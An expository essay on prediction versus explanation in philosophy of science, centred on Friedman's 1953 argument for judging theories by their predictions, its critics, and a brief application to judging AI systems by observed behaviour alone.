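# Prediction versus explanation: Friedman's black-box argument and the judging of AI systems by behaviour alone

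## What separates predicting from explaining?

Two of the main aims of science are to predict, which means making claims about facts not yet observed, and to explain, which means saying why something happens. Scientists can often do both, as when an astronomer uses the law of gravitation to compute the date of the next eclipse and to explain why it will happen. But it is possible to do one without the other, and philosophers have long disagreed about how much that matters. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman made one of the best-known arguments in this dispute, that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions (the statements a theory starts from, such as "firms maximise profit"). The dispute has since reached artificial intelligence, because people often have to judge an AI system as a black box, meaning that they can observe its inputs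 and outputs but do not know or understand its inner workings.

"Prediction" here can concern the past as well as the future. The philosopher Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, ties the word to what the predictor knows rather than to the date of the event. A geologist who names the fossil that an undug layer of rock will contain is predicting, although the animal died millions of years ago. Accommodation, by contrast, means fitting a theory to evidence already in hand. Predictivists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines them, hold that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it.

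### Babylonian forecasts and Ionian theories

In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin compared Babylonian astronomers with the Ionians, Greek thinkers on the eastern shore of the Aegean. The Babylonians forecast events in the sky by arithmetic, without a theory of what the heavenly bodies were or why they moved. The Ionians had theories about the nature of the heavens but could forecast very little with them. Toulmin returned to the subject with June Goodfield in *The Fabric of the Heavens*, where they grant that Babylonian astronomy made eclipses and planetary movements predictable, "but it made them no more intelligible than before," in a passage quoted on the blog site Science 2.0.

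On one tablet, a scribe uses simple arithmetic to work out how far Jupiter moves in 60 days. Its daily movement along the zodiac is 12 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree) when it first appears at dawn and 9½ minutes 60 days later. The average is 10¾ minutes a day, so Jupiter covers 10¾ degrees. For longer forecasts, the astronomers needed the distance along the zodiac between one appearance of a planet and the next, which varies. Rochberg (2018), in *Reasoning, Representing, and Modeling in Babylonian Astronomy*, describes two ways they calculated it. In System A, they divided the zodiac into zones, in the simplest version one fast and one slow, and the distance depended on where the planet stood. In System B, the distance rose and fell in a regular zigzag between a highest and a lowest value, and they calculated each value from its line number in the table, which has no physical effect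 on the planet. Rochberg still counts this work as modelling because the quantities stand for real events in the sky, but finds that neither system describes how planets physically move.

Toulmin's contrast slightly oversimplifies the Greek side. *On early Greek astronomy* objects to treating the natural philosophers as a sideline to science, and points to Anaxagoras, who according to Plato and Theophrastus had a causal explanation of lunar eclipses a generation before the astronomer Meton. Knowing that the earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, one can work out that they happen only at a full moon, when the earth is between the sun and the moon, but not at which full moon. Someone with a Babylonian table could pick out the month without knowing that a shadow was involved.

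### The thesis that explanation and prediction share one form

The most influential modern account of explanation left little room for such a contrast. The philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, took an explanation to be a deductive argument. Its premises are statements of particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ, and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ. Its conclusion, E, describes the event. They set four requirements:

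- E must follow logically from the premises.
- The premises must include laws that the deduction really needs.
- The premises must be open to test by observation or experiment.
- The premises must be true.

One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury dips briefly before it rises. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that the water is hot. The laws concern how fast glass conducts heat and how much glass and mercury expand when heated. Together they entail that the glass expands first, so the mercury drops, and that the mercury then warms and expands more than the glass, so it rises.

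This argument is an explanation if someone gives it after the mercury has dipped and risen, and a prediction if someone gives it beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that no explanation is fully adequate unless its premises "could have served as a basis for predicting the phenomenon under consideration." By this standard, "the car overturned because a tyre burst" is incomplete, since nobody could have foreseen the accident from the burst tyre alone. Douglas thinks this view appealed partly because many philosophers of the time suspected that explanation was disguised metaphysics, and treating it as only a prediction given after the event made it seem harmless.

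Hempel later split the thesis into two claims, that every explanation of this kind could have served as a prediction and that every non-statistical scientific prediction is an explanation. Critics attacked both. Against the first, Michael Scriven argued that evolutionary biologists explain without predicting, and Norwood Russell Hanson argued that quantum mechanics explains single events that, according to the theory itself, nobody could have predicted. The second claim is the one that bears on black boxes, and two everyday examples seriously weakened it. The philosopher of science Salmon describes both examples in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*.

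Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever the reading on a working barometer drops sharply. If the reading drops sharply this morning, one can deduce that a storm will follow. This deduction is useful to sailors, and it has the form that Hempel and Oppenheim required of an explanation. But the drop in the reading does not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions in the region cause both.

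The flagpole example, which Salmon credits to Sylvain Bromberger, shows that one can deduce a fact from a law without explaining it. If a pole has height h and the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, the shadow on level ground has length s = h / tan θ. A 10-metre pole with the sun at 30 degrees casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres, and the height of the pole helps to explain that length. The same law of light also gives h = s × tan θ, so a surveyor could just as validly deduce the pole's height from the shadow and the angle. But few people would accept that the pole is 10 metres tall because its shadow is 17.3 metres long, since the shadow doesn't cause the pole's height.

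A third case shows that a prediction can rest on a factor that has no bearing on the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives Salmon's example of John Jones, a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so becomes pregnant, so we can safely predict that Jones will not. The generalisation is true, but the pills are not the reason he does not become pregnant.

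By the late 1960s, Douglas reports, most philosophers had given up the idea that explanation and prediction mirror each other. Some still thought explanation required deduction from laws and looked for what else it needed, while others, more radically, thought the whole approach had mistaken the purpose of explaining. Douglas thinks the reaction went too far, because philosophers stopped asking what prediction contributes to explanation. She proposes judging a scientific explanation by its power to generate new, testable predictions, and regards one that generates none as suspect. That seems right as a test of the Ionians' explanations, but it doesn't follow that someone who predicts well has explained anything.

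### Causes and mechanisms

Causation is the obvious candidate for what explanation adds to prediction, and the philosopher James Woodward has given a practical definition of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) states that C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a deliberate change to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm. Sawing a metre off the flagpole shortens its shadow to about 15.6 metres, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its far end doesn't change the pole's height.

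On this account, a causal explanation lets a person answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". It combines a causal generalisation with the actual conditions, so one can derive both what happened and what would have happened under other conditions. Explanations vary in how many other conditions they cover. For a given spring, Hooke's law (the spring's pull is proportional to how far one stretches it) gives correct answers over a range of distances, but wrong ones once one stretches the spring so far that it breaks.

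One can know that C causes E without knowing how. A randomised trial can establish that a drug brings about recovery while the patient's body remains a black box. The trial does not identify the mechanism, which consists of the parts of a system and the causal interactions among them that produce its behaviour. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, who did much to bring the idea into current philosophy in 2000, describe mechanisms in terms of entities and their activities, such as pushing or attracting. A biologist gives the mechanism of a nerve impulse by describing the cell's membrane, the channels in it, the charged particles on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close.

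Philosophers disagree about how detailed a description of a mechanism must be to explain something. The best-known model of the nerve impulse, by Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, gave a role to the opening and closing of channels but did not specify the molecular machinery behind it. Craver therefore calls it a "mechanism sketch". Other philosophers reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least do it no harm. So knowledge of a mechanism comes in degrees, and a system we understand at one level may still be a black box at another.

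Some good explanations also cite no cause. Douglas repeats one from the philosopher Peter Lipton, about air force pilots who seemed to fly worse after praise and better after criticism. A more ordinary flight tends to follow an unusually good or bad one. This tendency, called regression to the mean, explains the pattern even if the instructors' words had no effect. Most disputes about black boxes, however, concern causes.

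### What a theory is for

Someone might accept these distinctions and still ask why a forecaster should care. Instrumentalism is the view that theories are tools for prediction and need not be true. An instrumentalist would judge System A by whether the planets appeared when and where the tables put them, not by whether the zodiac really has a fast zone and a slow one. Science 2.0 raises a modern version of the question in genetics, which is whether researchers who can predict how a DNA variant affects cancer risk also need to understand why it does.

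Scientific realism is the opposing view that theories should describe the world truly, including its hidden causes. In the nineteenth century, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell modelled a gas by analogy with billiard balls in a box. A realist wants to know whether a gas really consists of tiny moving bodies. If it didn't, the realist would count that as a failure of the theory, however well the calculated pressures matched the measured ones. Rochberg observes that present-day scientific values tend to favour realism, and warns against reading those values into Babylonian work.

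Someone who has only a record of past observations can still predict by induction, which is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Salmon recounts that long before Newton, mariners knew that the tides vary with the position and phase of the moon. They had seen this many times and correctly expected it to continue, although they knew of no causal connection between the two. Whether people who rely on this kind of induction get any warning of its failure is a separate, harder question.

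Underdetermination is the situation in which the available evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pair of causal structures that statistics alone cannot tell apart. Suppose that a survey measures poor sleep, stress and headaches. Perhaps stress causes both the poor sleep and the headaches. Or perhaps poor sleep causes stress, which then causes headaches. On either hypothesis poor sleepers have more headaches, and on either hypothesis the link disappears among people with the same level of stress:

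P(headache | stress, poor sleep) = P(headache | stress)

More survey data of the same sort will not show which hypothesis is right, but an intervention could. If researchers improve people's sleep and change nothing else directly, headaches should become rarer under the second hypothesis and stay as common as before under the first. Two theories can therefore fit all the passive observations made so far but predict different results from an intervention.

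### AI as the theory and AI as the thing under study

An AI model can serve as a theory or be the subject of one, and the two cases are easy to confuse.

In one case the model serves as a theory of something else, such as the atmosphere. A meteorologist might forecast tomorrow's weather with a neural network, a program containing a very large number of values that a computer has adjusted to fit past weather records. As with the Babylonian tables, we can ask whether the network's forecasts come true and whether anything in its calculations corresponds to the processes that make the weather.

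In the other case, the AI system is itself the subject. Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot a thousand requests for help with breaking into computers, and the chatbot refuses every one. The theory here is the evaluator's hypothesis about the chatbot, which can be Babylonian or Ionian. A Babylonian hypothesis states a regularity, such as "It refuses requests of this sort." An Ionian hypothesis proposes a hidden cause, such as "It refuses them because its internal computations register the harmful purpose," and may be false even if the evaluator recorded every refusal correctly.

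The word "performance" covers both a weather network's forecasts and a chatbot's behaviour, but the two provide different kinds of evidence. When the network forecasts rain and rain falls, a theory has passed a test. When the chatbot refuses a request, the evaluator has made one more observation, like recording another position of Jupiter. The refusal tests a theory only if the evaluator had already predicted what the chatbot would do.

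## What did Friedman argue, and how far did he follow it himself?

Friedman wanted economists to judge a theory only by testing predictions made before the result is known. He argued this in "The Methodology of Positive Economics", the opening essay of a book he published in 1953. The philosopher Hausman (2007) reprints the essay in full in *The Philosophy of Economics* and calls it the twentieth century's most influential work on economic methodology.

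Friedman's argument arose from a dispute about surveys of businessmen. In the standard theory, a firm maximises profit by expanding output until the cost of making one more unit (marginal cost) equals the revenue from selling it (marginal revenue), and it hires workers by similar reasoning. R. J. Hall and C. J. Hitch in 1939, and R. A. Lester in 1946, published surveys in which businessmen did not report setting prices or hiring in this way. Lester thought it would be "utterly impractical" for the manager of a complex plant to work out the marginal figures. R. A. Gordon concluded that businessmen price by the average cost of a unit and want satisfactory profits more than maximum ones. Friedman replied that asking businessmen how they decide is about as good a test of economics as "asking octogenarians how they account for their long life" is of theories of longevity. He thought surveys might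 suggest new hypotheses but were almost useless for testing them. Lester had also cited figures on how employment responded to changes in the minimum wage. Friedman thought this was the right sort of evidence and complained that almost everyone in the debate had ignored it.

### The case for judging by predictions

Friedman begins by separating positive economics, which concerns what is, from normative economics, which concerns what ought to be. He thinks most policy disputes are about the positive part. For example, supporters and opponents of a minimum wage both want people to earn a living wage, but they disagree about how many workers the law would put out of a job. Better predictions could settle much of that dispute.

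He therefore argues that the ultimate goal of a positive science is a theory that correctly predicts facts not yet observed. For him, as for Douglas, these facts may lie in the past. He says economists should reject a hypothesis if experience contradicts its predictions often, or more often than it contradicts a rival's. They should trust one that has survived many chances to be contradicted, though no amount of evidence can prove it. The philosopher Karl Popper held a similar view. Hoyningen-Huene (2017), in *Revisiting Friedman’s F53*, quotes Friedman's recollection that long talks with Popper in 1947 played "a not negligible role" in the essay.

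Friedman then counts only predictions about "the class of phenomena the hypothesis is designed to explain". An economist who designs a theory to predict market prices can test it against those prices, but not against a manager's account of how he chose them. Picchio, in *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered*, calls this rule the relevance criterion and points out that it goes beyond ordinary instrumentalism. A standard instrumentalist cares about all of a theory's observable predictions, whatever its author meant to explain.

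The same rule determines what Friedman calls an assumption, as his example of basing-point pricing shows. Under this system, all the sellers of a product such as steel charge for freight from one agreed town, wherever the steel comes from. An economist studying markets might assume that firms seek the largest returns, by monopoly if they can, and deduce that they will adopt basing-point pricing when producers are few, transport is expensive and the law forbids open price agreements. A prosecutor might instead assume that firms use basing-point pricing to collude, and deduce that they are conspiring. Letters and memoranda are then the relevant test. Friedman warns that a hypothesis that works for the economist may not work for the prosecutor, though success in one use gives some reason to hope for success in the other.

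This leads Friedman to his best-known claim, that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". An important theory explains a lot with a little, so it has to leave out most of what is true about a situation. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market would include the colour of each trader's eyes. Economists leave out eye colour and include costs because costs make more difference to what firms do. But Friedman argues that they can know this only by checking whether including costs improves a theory's predictions. On his view, then, the predictions determine whether an assumption is realistic enough. He doesn't treat falsehood as a merit in itself, and he adds in a footnote that unrealistic assumptions don't guarantee a significant theory.

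The wheat example shows only that every theory must be incomplete, which is less than Friedman claims. A theory can leave out eye colour without being wrong about it, but a theory that credits managers with calculations they never make contains a false assumption.

### Falling bodies, leaves and billiards

Friedman's main example comes from physics. In a vacuum near the earth's surface, a body falls with a constant acceleration g of about 32 feet per second per second. The distance s, in feet, that it falls in t seconds is

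s = ½gt²

Suppose someone drops a compact metal ball from a roof 144 feet high. Solving for t gives

t = √(2s/g) = √(288/32) = 3 seconds

The ball falls through air, not a vacuum, but it will take very nearly 3 seconds. The formula also gives 3 seconds for a feather, which takes far longer. It also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet. By the formula, the ball reaches 20,000 feet after √(20,000/32) = 25 seconds, moving at 800 feet per second and still speeding up. In fact it takes noticeably longer, and it reaches its top speed well before it hits the ground.

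Checking whether the assumption of a vacuum is true would not have revealed these limits. The air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch for both the ball and the feather, and that number doesn't show whether the pressure is close enough to zero. In other units, the same pressure is 2,160 pounds per square foot or 0.0075 tons per square inch. At 30,000 feet the pressure is much lower, so the assumption is closer to the truth, yet the prediction is worse. Friedman concludes that people learn where the formula works by using it, and that a statement of those conditions is part of the hypothesis. How much error to accept depends on how accurate the rival theories are and on what greater accuracy would require.

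This is a good argument against judging an assumption by how far it is from the truth. But Friedman also mentions a more general theory that physicists can use to calculate the effects of air resistance. With that theory, a person can work out that the formula will fail for a feather before dropping one, which they could not do from the formula and a record of successes with metal balls alone.

Friedman next supposes that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, knew the physics of light and could move at once to any free spot. This is an as-if hypothesis, which claims that things behave as they would if some assumption were true, without claiming that it is true. It implies that leaves will generally be denser on the south side of a tree than on the north, but less so, or not at all, where something shades the south side. Observation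 confirms this, and it doesn't matter to Friedman that leaves don't know any physics. He still prefers the ordinary account, in which leaves grow more thickly where there is more sun, because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived tests on many other phenomena, not because its assumptions are more realistic.

The billiard player comes from a 1948 paper on choices involving risk that Friedman wrote with L. J. Savage. Friedman and Savage suggest that one could predict an expert's shots very well by supposing that he knows the mathematics of the balls' paths, judges the angles exactly by eye and calculates instantly. Nobody believes that he does this, and he may say that he "just figures it out" and then rub a rabbit's foot for luck. They argue that we trust the hypothesis because a player who couldn't get much the same results in some other way would not be an expert. The economist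 Starmer finds clear traces of Friedman's 1953 method in the pair's work on risk.

### Why firms might behave as if they maximised returns

Friedman applies the same reasoning to business. He claims that, over a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they were trying to maximise their expected returns and had all the information they needed to succeed. A businessman may say that he prices at average cost, but Friedman considers this about as relevant to the hypothesis as a billiard player's rabbit's foot is to predicting his shots.

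Friedman used selection to explain why a false assumption about businessmen can give true predictions about markets. Firms may make decisions by habit, by chance or in any other way. If a firm's decisions happen to match those that would maximise returns, it prospers and gains the resources to expand. Otherwise, it tends to lose resources and can survive only if someone outside keeps adding more. Over time, most of the remaining firms act like maximisers, whatever their managers think they are doing. The economist Armen Alchian had published a similar argument in 1950.

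With this argument Friedman goes beyond counting successful predictions and describes a mechanism, though it operates across a whole industry and leaves each firm a black box. The economist Herbert Simon, in a reply that Hausman also reprints, objected that nobody can test this mechanism by direct observation. To see whether only the profit-maximisers survive, an observer would have to identify them, and the observer is no better placed than the firms to work out which course would have earned the most. Another gap in the argument is that competition removes firms that do worse than their rivals, so the best of several mediocre firms can survive without coming close to the maximum profit.

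Friedman put more weight on the hypothesis's track record, but his account of it is rather thin for an argument that rests entirely on predictive success. He wrote that economists had applied the hypothesis to countless particular problems and that experience had repeatedly failed to contradict it. He admitted that this evidence was very hard to document because it was scattered through memoranda, articles and books, most of which were not written to test the hypothesis.

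Friedman gives one case in detail. To predict how a lasting rise in the federal cigarette tax would affect retail prices, he would treat cigarette companies as if they were perfect competitors, meaning firms that sell identical products and are each too small to influence the price. The same assumption would have led to wrong predictions of how the companies would respond to price controls in the Second World War. Their costs must have risen, and perfect competitors facing higher costs and a fixed price would have produced fewer cigarettes, but production increased substantially. Friedman explains that each company wanted to protect its market share and its brand, and that a wartime tax on excess profits shifted much of the cost of doing so to the government.

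Friedman adds that economists would "doubtless" have foreseen this exception. Perhaps, but they would have done so by knowing that the companies had brands to protect, which is knowledge of the firms' motives. Friedman accepts that choosing a model takes judgement and that nobody can write complete rules for it. He compares the choice to deciding how to treat a chalk mark. Someone drawing a demand curve treats it as a line, someone colouring a map treats it as a surface, and a manufacturer who needs to know how fast people use up chalk treats it as a solid.

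### Choosing among infinitely many hypotheses

Friedman admits early in the essay that prediction alone cannot pick out one theory. Observed facts are finite in number, while possible hypotheses are infinite. If one hypothesis fits the evidence, infinitely many do. This is a strong form of underdetermination, because more evidence can eliminate some hypotheses but can never leave only one.

His example is a tax on a product whose price then rises by exactly the amount of the tax. One hypothesis is that the sellers are in perfect competition and can supply any quantity at the same unit cost, c. The price is then c before the tax and c + t after a tax of t. But the seller could also be a monopolist, if demand has the right shape. Friedman does not work out the shape, but one that fits is a demand curve on which sales fall by the same proportion each time the price goes up by a penny:

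Q = Ae^(−p/b)

Here Q is the quantity sold, p is the price, and A and b are constants. The monopolist's profit, (p − c)Q, is greatest when p = c + b. The tax raises the cost of each unit to c + t, so the best price becomes c + t + b, which is again an increase of exactly t.

Friedman appeals to simplicity and fruitfulness to choose among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. A theory is simpler if it requires less initial knowledge to make a prediction. It is more fruitful if its predictions are more precise and cover a wider area, and if it suggests more lines of research. He concedes that nobody can define either quality completely objectively, and that the choice "must to some extent be arbitrary".

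Picchio suggests that this admission may explain why Friedman said so little in favour of explanation as a goal. If scientists can never rationally decide which of the hypotheses that fit the evidence is true, they may as well concentrate on prediction. Picchio also thinks the tax example is weak, because some basic testing would probably reveal which hypothesis was right. The algebra supports this objection, since the monopolist always charges b more than the unit cost and the competitive firms do not. An economist who could see the sellers' accounts could therefore tell the two hypotheses apart, even though both fit the same price change.

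### Two drafts and a change of tone

Friedman's position varies across the essay's six sections. In sections II and III, he writes that comparing predictions with experience is the only relevant test of a hypothesis, and that examining the assumptions just confuses matters. In section IV, he gives assumptions three uses. They can be a short way of stating a theory, as when one sentence about leaves seeking sunlight replaces a long list of rules. They can also help specify the conditions in which a theory should hold, and provide indirect evidence for it.

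He illustrates this indirect evidence with the hypothesis that there will be less employment discrimination in more competitive industries. The hypothesis assumes that employers in those industries pursue money single-mindedly. An economist will find the hypothesis plausible before seeing any data on discrimination, because the same assumption has worked well elsewhere in economics. A sociologist, who is used to theories in which money matters less, will be more suspicious. Friedman insists that the decisive test is still whether the hypothesis works for the phenomena it is about. But people often have to judge a hypothesis before anyone has run that test, and he now lets them take its assumptions into account.

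The drafting history largely explains this shift. Picchio reports that J. Daniel Hammond, a historian of economics, found two earlier drafts, one written around the summer of 1948 and the other around the autumn of 1952. In the later draft, Friedman considerably revised the second half, and section IV was entirely new. Hammond attributes its more moderate position to criticism of the first draft by the economists Arthur Burns and George Stigler. So Friedman seems to have added the concession after first making the argument without it, and he left the earlier, blunter sentences in place.

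Friedman did little to clarify what he had meant. In a 1988 interview with Hammond, he said, "I don't really remember why I wrote that article". The remark appears in *Early drafts of Friedman's methodology essay* (2009), a chapter in a book edited by the philosopher Uskali Mäki. Boumans (2024), in *Analysis without Theory*, traces much of the essay to Friedman's time at the Statistical Research Group during the Second World War, where he had to draw conclusions from "lousy data" that came from uncontrolled experience rather than planned experiments.

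### Instrumentalist, realist or neither

Friedman is usually read as an instrumentalist, and the economist Lawrence Boland gave the best-known defence of this reading in 1979. It fits sections II and III well, as well as Friedman's habit of putting "explain" in quotation marks. Hirsch and De Marchi (1984), in *Methodology*, object that Boland considered only one aspect of a single essay and did not try to account for Friedman's other work, such as his very large statistical studies, of a kind most economists did not carry out. They see Friedman as a pragmatist like the American philosopher John Dewey, who also criticised economists for basing their theories on premises rather than tested consequences. In their view, Friedman wanted usable predictions but also thought that a science advances by finding regularities first and explaining them afterwards.

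Some passages sound plainly realist. In section V Friedman writes that "appearances are deceptive" and that science looks for a simpler, more fundamental structure beneath them. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, argues that the essay contains no single well-defined doctrine. He calls it an "F-Mix" of ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients from which readers can construct several positions, and he uses them to construct a realist one. The falling ball fits a realist version, because saying that it falls as if in a vacuum means that the air makes almost no difference to its fall, which is true. The leaves are harder to fit in, because no part of the story about their knowledge and choices is even roughly true.

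Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, thinks it is a mistake to ask whether Friedman was an instrumentalist or a realist. An instrumentalist would have no reason to praise unrealistic assumptions, because whether assumptions are realistic doesn't matter to an instrumentalist, while a realist might tolerate them but would hardly recommend them. He counts 173 expressions in the essay, including about half of the uses of "assumption", that Friedman put in quotation marks to show that he did not mean them in the usual sense. Friedman seldom said what he did mean, and Hoyningen-Huene finds the answer in the sociologist Max Weber's "ideal types", a term Friedman also uses. In Friedman's usage, an ideal type is a deliberately simplified model, such as a perfectly competitive firm, that isolates the features that matter for a particular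 problem.

Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, departs furthest from the usual reading. He calls Friedman a causal realist, someone who thinks science should discover the true causal mechanisms beneath what we observe. Hoover relies mainly on how Friedman worked. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Friedman and the economist Anna Schwartz described in detail how banks, officials and institutions had acted. They also argued that the economy might not have collapsed so deeply in the early 1930s if Benjamin Strong, the head of the New York Federal Reserve Bank, had not died in 1928. That claim makes sense only if the economy has a real causal structure that would have produced a different result had Strong lived.

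Friedman hardly ever used the word "cause", which is an obvious difficulty for Hoover. Hoover found "cause" or "causal" only nine times in the 814 pages of the *Monetary History*, and four of those uses were by Federal Reserve officials. But the book is full of substitutes, such as "produced" and "influenced". Friedman told Hammond that he disliked the word because every cause has an earlier cause behind it, so the search for *the* cause of anything never ends. He could avoid the word for that reason and still be interested in causes.

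### The pin theory of the business cycle

Friedman and Schwartz came closest to testing the 1953 rule against their own judgement in a thought experiment in *Money and Business Cycles* (1963), which considers how the quantity of money changes between boom and recession. In a passage Hoover quotes, they ask how anyone can be sure whether money influences the economy or the economy influences money. They then imagine that someone has collected equally good evidence about the production of dressmakers' pins.

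Over nine decades, pin production has followed a regular cycle. It peaks well before business in general peaks, and reaches its low point well before business does. Large swings in pins go with large swings in business. Friedman and Schwartz then add some statistics that involve "autonomous expenditure", which is spending, such as much business investment, that does not depend on current income. Many of their opponents thought that this spending drove the cycle. Write P for pin production, A for autonomous expenditure, C for consumption and r for the correlation between two of them. A quantity after the vertical bar is one that the statistician holds constant. The imagined findings are

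r(P, C) > r(A, C)

r(P, C | A) = r(P, C)

r(A, C | P) = 0, on average

Pins track consumption more closely than autonomous expenditure does, and holding autonomous expenditure constant doesn't weaken the relationship. Once a forecaster knows the figures for pins, the figures for autonomous expenditure add nothing on average. On these results alone, the pin theory does better than a theory that many economists took seriously.

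Friedman and Schwartz wrote that such findings, even if proved beyond doubt, "would persuade neither us nor our readers" to adopt the pin theory. They gave three reasons. First, pins are a trifling part of the economy, while money is everywhere in it, and one expects an effect to be roughly proportional to its cause. Second, one can think of ways a large change in money might affect the economy, but none for pins. Third, no serious student of business cycles had ever proposed a pin theory.

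The last reason is weak, since a new theory is one that nobody has proposed before. The other two are about how the economy works, not how well the theory predicts. Hoover concludes that Friedman cared whether a theory's assumptions were true, and he rejects as "too easy and too lazy" the reply that Friedman simply contradicted himself. The essay leaves some room for what Friedman did here. The imagined evidence for pins is only as good as the evidence for money, so the choice between them is open, and section IV permits indirect evidence in such cases. But by the stricter rule of sections II and III, how money affects business is no more relevant to a theory of the business cycle than a businessman's thoughts are to a theory of prices.

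Friedman and Schwartz had little confidence in their understanding of the channel beyond an "impressionistic blueprint", and they called for research to establish it more precisely so that economists could predict the effects of monetary disturbances more accurately. In their view, then, even a rough idea of the mechanism was enough to distinguish money from pins. Picchio finds Friedman looking beyond a good statistical fit again in 1968, when he criticised the Phillips curve, a relationship between inflation and unemployment.

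## Do false assumptions count against a theory that predicts well?

False assumptions count against a theory that predicts well, but mainly as a warning about untested cases. Several of Friedman's critics claimed more than this, and his defenders have good answers to them, but not to Hausman, who compared judging a theory only by its predictions to judging a used car only by a road test.

### Samuelson's logic and Wong's complaint

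The economist Paul Samuelson attacked Friedman's essay at an American Economic Association session whose papers appeared in 1963. He called its doctrine the "F-twist". *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) quotes his definition, under which some reasonably accurate consequences are enough to vindicate a theory, and the unrealism of its assumptions is "quite irrelevant to its validity and worth".

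Samuelson answered with logic. Let B be the theory, A a compact set of assumptions that is equivalent to it, and C the set of all its consequences. Every statement follows from itself, so C includes the whole of B, and with it every assumption in A. The three are therefore logically equivalent:

A ⇔ B ⇔ C

If an assumption in A is false, then C contains that false assumption, so no theory can have a false assumption and only true consequences.

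Friedman cared about only some of the consequences, which Samuelson's notation labels C−. If only C− agrees with the facts, the evidence supports only B−, the part of the theory equivalent to C−. Herbert Simon, who spoke at the same session, stated the theory of the firm in a form that makes this easier to see:

- X: businessmen want to maximise profits.
- Y: they can and do make the calculations that identify the most profitable course.
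- Z: prices and quantities in the market are those that maximise firms' profits.

X and Y together imply Z. They also imply that an honest manager will describe making such calculations, but Lester's managers did not. If market data agree with Z, it would still be a fallacy to conclude that Y is true, like concluding from a wet street that it has rained when a cleaning truck may have passed.

Friedman did not commit that fallacy, because he never claimed that Y was true. Samuelson's logic also shows only that something in C is false, and the false statement may have nothing to do with prices. But part of the objection still holds. Simon points out that economists use X and Y to derive further claims about markets that they cannot test by direct observation, such as who ends up paying a tax. Evidence for Z supports those claims only if they follow from Z alone.

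Stanley Wong objected in 1973 that Friedman and Samuelson had both left out explanation. If a theory is equivalent to its consequences, it only restates them. Samuelson accepted something close to this. Boland, in *The Foundations of Economic Method*, reports that for Samuelson "explanation" was just the name for a better description. Wong thought a theory should offer at least a tentative answer to the question "Why?"

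Deichsel and Pyka (2009), in *A Pragmatic Reading of Friedman's Methodological Essay and What It Tells Us*, reply on Friedman's behalf that he did care about explanation, since he allowed theories to "predict" past events. This reply is weak, because someone can work out from an old barometer record that a storm followed without knowing why. Wong was right about what Friedman's rule leaves out, but a person who wants only forecasts need not care. To persuade that person, a critic has to show that false assumptions put the forecasts themselves at risk.

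### How close is close enough?

Most critics had accepted that economists had tested the claim that market prices and quantities are at the levels that maximize firms' profits, and had found it true. Simon called this nonsense. He had objected to the selection argument on the ground that outsiders cannot identify the most profitable course, and he thought the same objection applied here. Confidence in the claim would have to come from true assumptions about businessmen and true laws about how their actions combine in a market. But the evidence weighed heavily against the assumption that businessmen can and do work out the most profitable course. Simon proposed observing how businessmen decide, replacing the theory's assumptions about them with true ones, and building a new theory of markets on those.

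Simon also proposed a "principle of continuity of approximation". If real conditions are close enough to a theory's assumptions, the conclusions drawn from those assumptions will be approximately right. Galileo could assume a vacuum because real conditions are sometimes close enough to one. Simon considered an unreal premise a "necessary evil" that scientists accept because their ability to calculate is limited.

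An invented firm shows the principle at work. Suppose that its profit from making q units is

π(q) = 100q − q²

Profit is greatest at 50 units, where it is 2,500. A manager who guesses badly and makes 45 units earns 2,475. An economist who assumes perfect calculation will overestimate the firm's output by about 11 per cent and its profit by 1 per cent. As Simon's principle implies, the somewhat false assumption leads to somewhat wrong predictions.

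The principle has exceptions, and the economist Peter Diamond described one in 1971. Many shops sell the same product, which costs each of them the same amount. If shoppers can compare prices for free, competition pushes the price down to cost. But suppose each visit to another shop costs a shopper one penny. When all the shops charge the same price, any of them can add half a penny without losing customers, because going elsewhere would cost more than it saved. All the shops can do the same, again and again, until the price reaches the one a monopolist would choose. The assumption of free comparison was wrong by only a penny, but the predicted price was badly wrong. Anyone who relies on a false assumption therefore needs a reason to think that a small error in it will cause only a small error in the prediction, and that takes knowledge of how the market works.

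Simon wanted economists to ask how much error they could tolerate. Statisticians call a deviation "significant" if chance is unlikely to have produced it. With enough data, even a deviation of a tenth of one per cent can be significant, though few forecasters would mind an error that small.

Friedman could still ask how anyone can know that an approximation is close enough without checking the model's predictions. Ivarola (2018), in *A plea for realistic assumptions in economic modelling*, grants that there may be no other way to know. But Ivarola argues that economists can tell which of two assumptions is closer to the truth without testing the model's predictions. For example, a researcher could watch managers set prices and learn that they add a fixed percentage to their costs more often than they calculate marginal revenue.

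Mäki adds that nobody tests an assumption directly. To find out whether people's preferences are consistent, a researcher must deduce what consistent people would choose in an experiment and then see what the subjects choose. So Friedman and his opponents both tested theories by their implications, but they disagreed about whether the implications about managers or those about market prices counted. Hausman likewise regards the answers to Lester's surveys as showing that a prediction of the theory of the firm failed.

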